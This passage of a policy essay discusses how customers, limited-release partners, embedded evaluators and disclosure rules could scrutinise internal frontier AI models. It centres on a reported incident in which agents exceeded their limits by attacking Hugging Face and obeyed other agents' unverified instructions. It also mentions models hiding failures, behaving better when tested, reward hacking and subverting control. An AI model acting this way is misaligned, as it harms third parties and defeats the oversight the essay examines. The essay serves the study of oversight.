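The same case also shows why customers may learn little from such a resemblance. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. With a drop that large, a model that attacked something in one of 50 internal runs might do so in fewer than one of 5,000 runs in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran the test itself and said only that the tendency "can" fall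 this much, so the usual difference may be smaller. Still, customers could use a model heavily without seeing what it does when its maker removes those protections.

Distillation makes the inference harder still. As the summarising experiment suggested, a smaller model may have the larger one's style without its judgement. Less obvious traits can also pass between models. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only when both started from the same base model.

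A lab's small public model often has a different base model from its large internal one, so customer feedback on the public model may not apply to the internal one. The large model might have a hidden trait that the small one lacks, or the small model might have faults of its own. Feedback is more reliable evidence about the internal model when the lab sells the same model with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic says it does with Fable and Mythos. Even then, customers learn about the model's underlying tendencies mainly from the cases that get past the safeguards.

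Outsiders can't make either inference without knowing how the two models are related. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) therefore ask labs to say whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, and whether the lab distilled one from the other. They suggest that a lab worried about competitors could tell auditors and regulators first and publish the information after a short delay.

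### Failures that customers would not have seen

Customers would probably have missed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack even if OpenAI had sold Internal Model 1. They would have used it with more safeguards, and few would have asked thousands of agents to solve security tasks that no model had solved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model just before release could not have caught the incident either, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

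Much of this objection is right. If a model successfully conceals its failures, customers will report almost none of them, even across 50 million tasks a day. Someone who worries mainly about a model that hides its goals therefore has little reason to count on customers to catch the problem, and loses little when a lab withholds the model.

But the agents' behaviour was only partly of this kind. They kept going when a task seemed impossible, and some accepted instructions from other agents without checking who had authorised them. They didn't attack Hugging Face out of a long-concealed plan. Ordinary customers give models impossible tasks, broken tools and badly written instructions every day. If a model had shown a milder version of the same fault, such as changing a company's passwords because it couldn't open a file, annoyed customers could have reported it, giving OpenAI a chance to learn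 about the tendency from a small failure.

General release also lets independent researchers look for hidden failures deliberately. They can design a situation in which a model has a reason to cheat, repeat it hundreds of times and publish the results. Unlike the lab, they can't read the model's private reasoning, but the lab doesn't choose their questions.

### What could take customers' place

Outsiders can learn about a withheld model in several other ways, which differ in what people see, who selects those people, and whether they can penalize the lab for a bad model.

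| Source of scrutiny | What it covers | Who controls access | Cost it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of a released model | The finished model, in any use they can think of | The lab sets terms, but almost anyone can buy | Lost revenue and bad publicity |
| Limited-release partners | The finished model, in work that the lab permits | The lab selects them | Cancelled contracts and private complaints |
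| Embedded evaluators | Training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | The lab selects them and negotiates the terms | A critical public report, or a public statement about what they could not see |
| System cards for internal models | Whatever the lab tested and chose to include | The lab writes them | A written record that others can hold against the lab later |
| Regular disclosures about internal use | Capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules | The lab answers, though a regulator can ask for more | The same record, plus questions from officials |

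Limited-release partners are the closest substitute for ordinary customers, since they use the finished model for real work. The companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could learn how well Mythos Preview finds flaws in software, and many of them have the expertise to notice when it is wrong. However, Anthropic limited them to cybersecurity, so they had no reason to find out how the model treats a lonely teenager or prepares a tax return. They also had access that their competitors lacked, and might have lost it by criticising the model publicly. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that this kind of release misses most of the benefits of selling a model to everyone, because many people need to use a model before outsiders understand what it can do. The post offers no measurements to support this guess, and a few dozen expert users may provide much of the useful information about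 a model with mainly cyber abilities.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a lab for weeks or months. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring them into Anthropic, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence about a model's safety can't be published because it would help criminals, and some, such as compute and training details, because it is valuable to competitors. An evaluator can see such evidence and publish a conclusion about it.

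METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld no information that METR considered important to its conclusions. But a one-month assessment can't reveal a problem that begins in the next training run. METR's assessment ended on 16 March, and the first note appeared in OpenAI's Artifactory eight weeks later.

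Anthropic's newer arrangement lasts longer and gives the evaluator more access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

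OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
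| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI uses after training |

These evaluators can see much that customers can't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside the company. They will study, among other questions, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, which would be very hard to determine from the outside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating).

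Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that the evaluators have narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations but agrees that the programme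 falls short of the pledge.

The Hugging Face case suggests that evaluators' access to staff matters a great deal. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it. An evaluator who could read internal messages or talk to anyone might have heard about it and asked what had happened next, while one who could speak only to approved staff would have learned of it only by luck.

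Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may hesitate to report concerns to outsiders.

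The labs choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic says an evaluator should be independent and hold no equity in the company it assesses. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

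An evaluator can still hurt a lab. A report that a model tried to sabotage its successor would alarm customers, investors and officials, even if nobody outside the lab could buy that model. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so obstructing it would do some damage to OpenAI's reputation. But a lab that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement, because the pledges and the White House accord behind them are voluntary. Customers have more power here, since a lab can't easily replace millions of them with more sympathetic ones.

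### What labs could disclose about internal models

Stix and colleagues proposed that labs write a system card before they use a model internally, not only before they sell it. Under their proposal, labs would share these cards with selected staff and government agencies, along with the results of tests for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend).

The system card for Mythos Preview shows that a lab can report in detail on a model it doesn't put on general sale. Outsiders learned from it that early versions had behaved badly inside Anthropic, which no customer could have told them. But a system card covers only what the lab thought to test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so a system card would not have covered it.

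Charnock and colleagues, whose work appeared at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, go further and list 15 questions for labs to answer. The questions cover a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and the company's internal rules. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also buy it. They would have a lab report whenever its internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They single out four questions as the most useful for the least trouble:

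- What concerning behaviour does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- Which safeguards apply to the internal model?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Honest answers could have drawn attention to a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company was monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its large training runs and in most of its internal programming work, but not in the evaluations that led to the break-in. A regulator who read that might have asked why OpenAI ran those evaluations without monitoring and with reduced safeguards.

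The 90-day interval is too long to catch a problem that develops this quickly. If OpenAI had filed a report on 11 May, the day before the first note, its next one would have been due on 9 August, four weeks after the attack. A report on a significant change in use might have come sooner, but OpenAI's use of the model hadn't obviously changed. Most of the company didn't know that the agents had found new ways to work.

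Charnock and colleagues recognise that outsiders can't easily check such reports. They think labs have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would remain on record and could embarrass the company later. That depends on somebody discovering the truth. Customers regularly expose false claims about products on sale, but an evaluator, an employee or a victim would have to expose a false claim about an internal model. The disclosure list therefore works better alongside embedded evaluators, who can compare a lab's answers with its records.

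None of these arrangements gives outsiders the power to stop a lab from using a model, and most of the pressure on OpenAI after the break-in came from other sources. The company quarantined Internal Model 1's weights, delayed its frontier training runs and moved staff to security and safety work. The Alabama attorney general sent it a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can impose a much larger penalty than an evaluator or a dissatisfied customer, but California sued four months after the agents' break-in.
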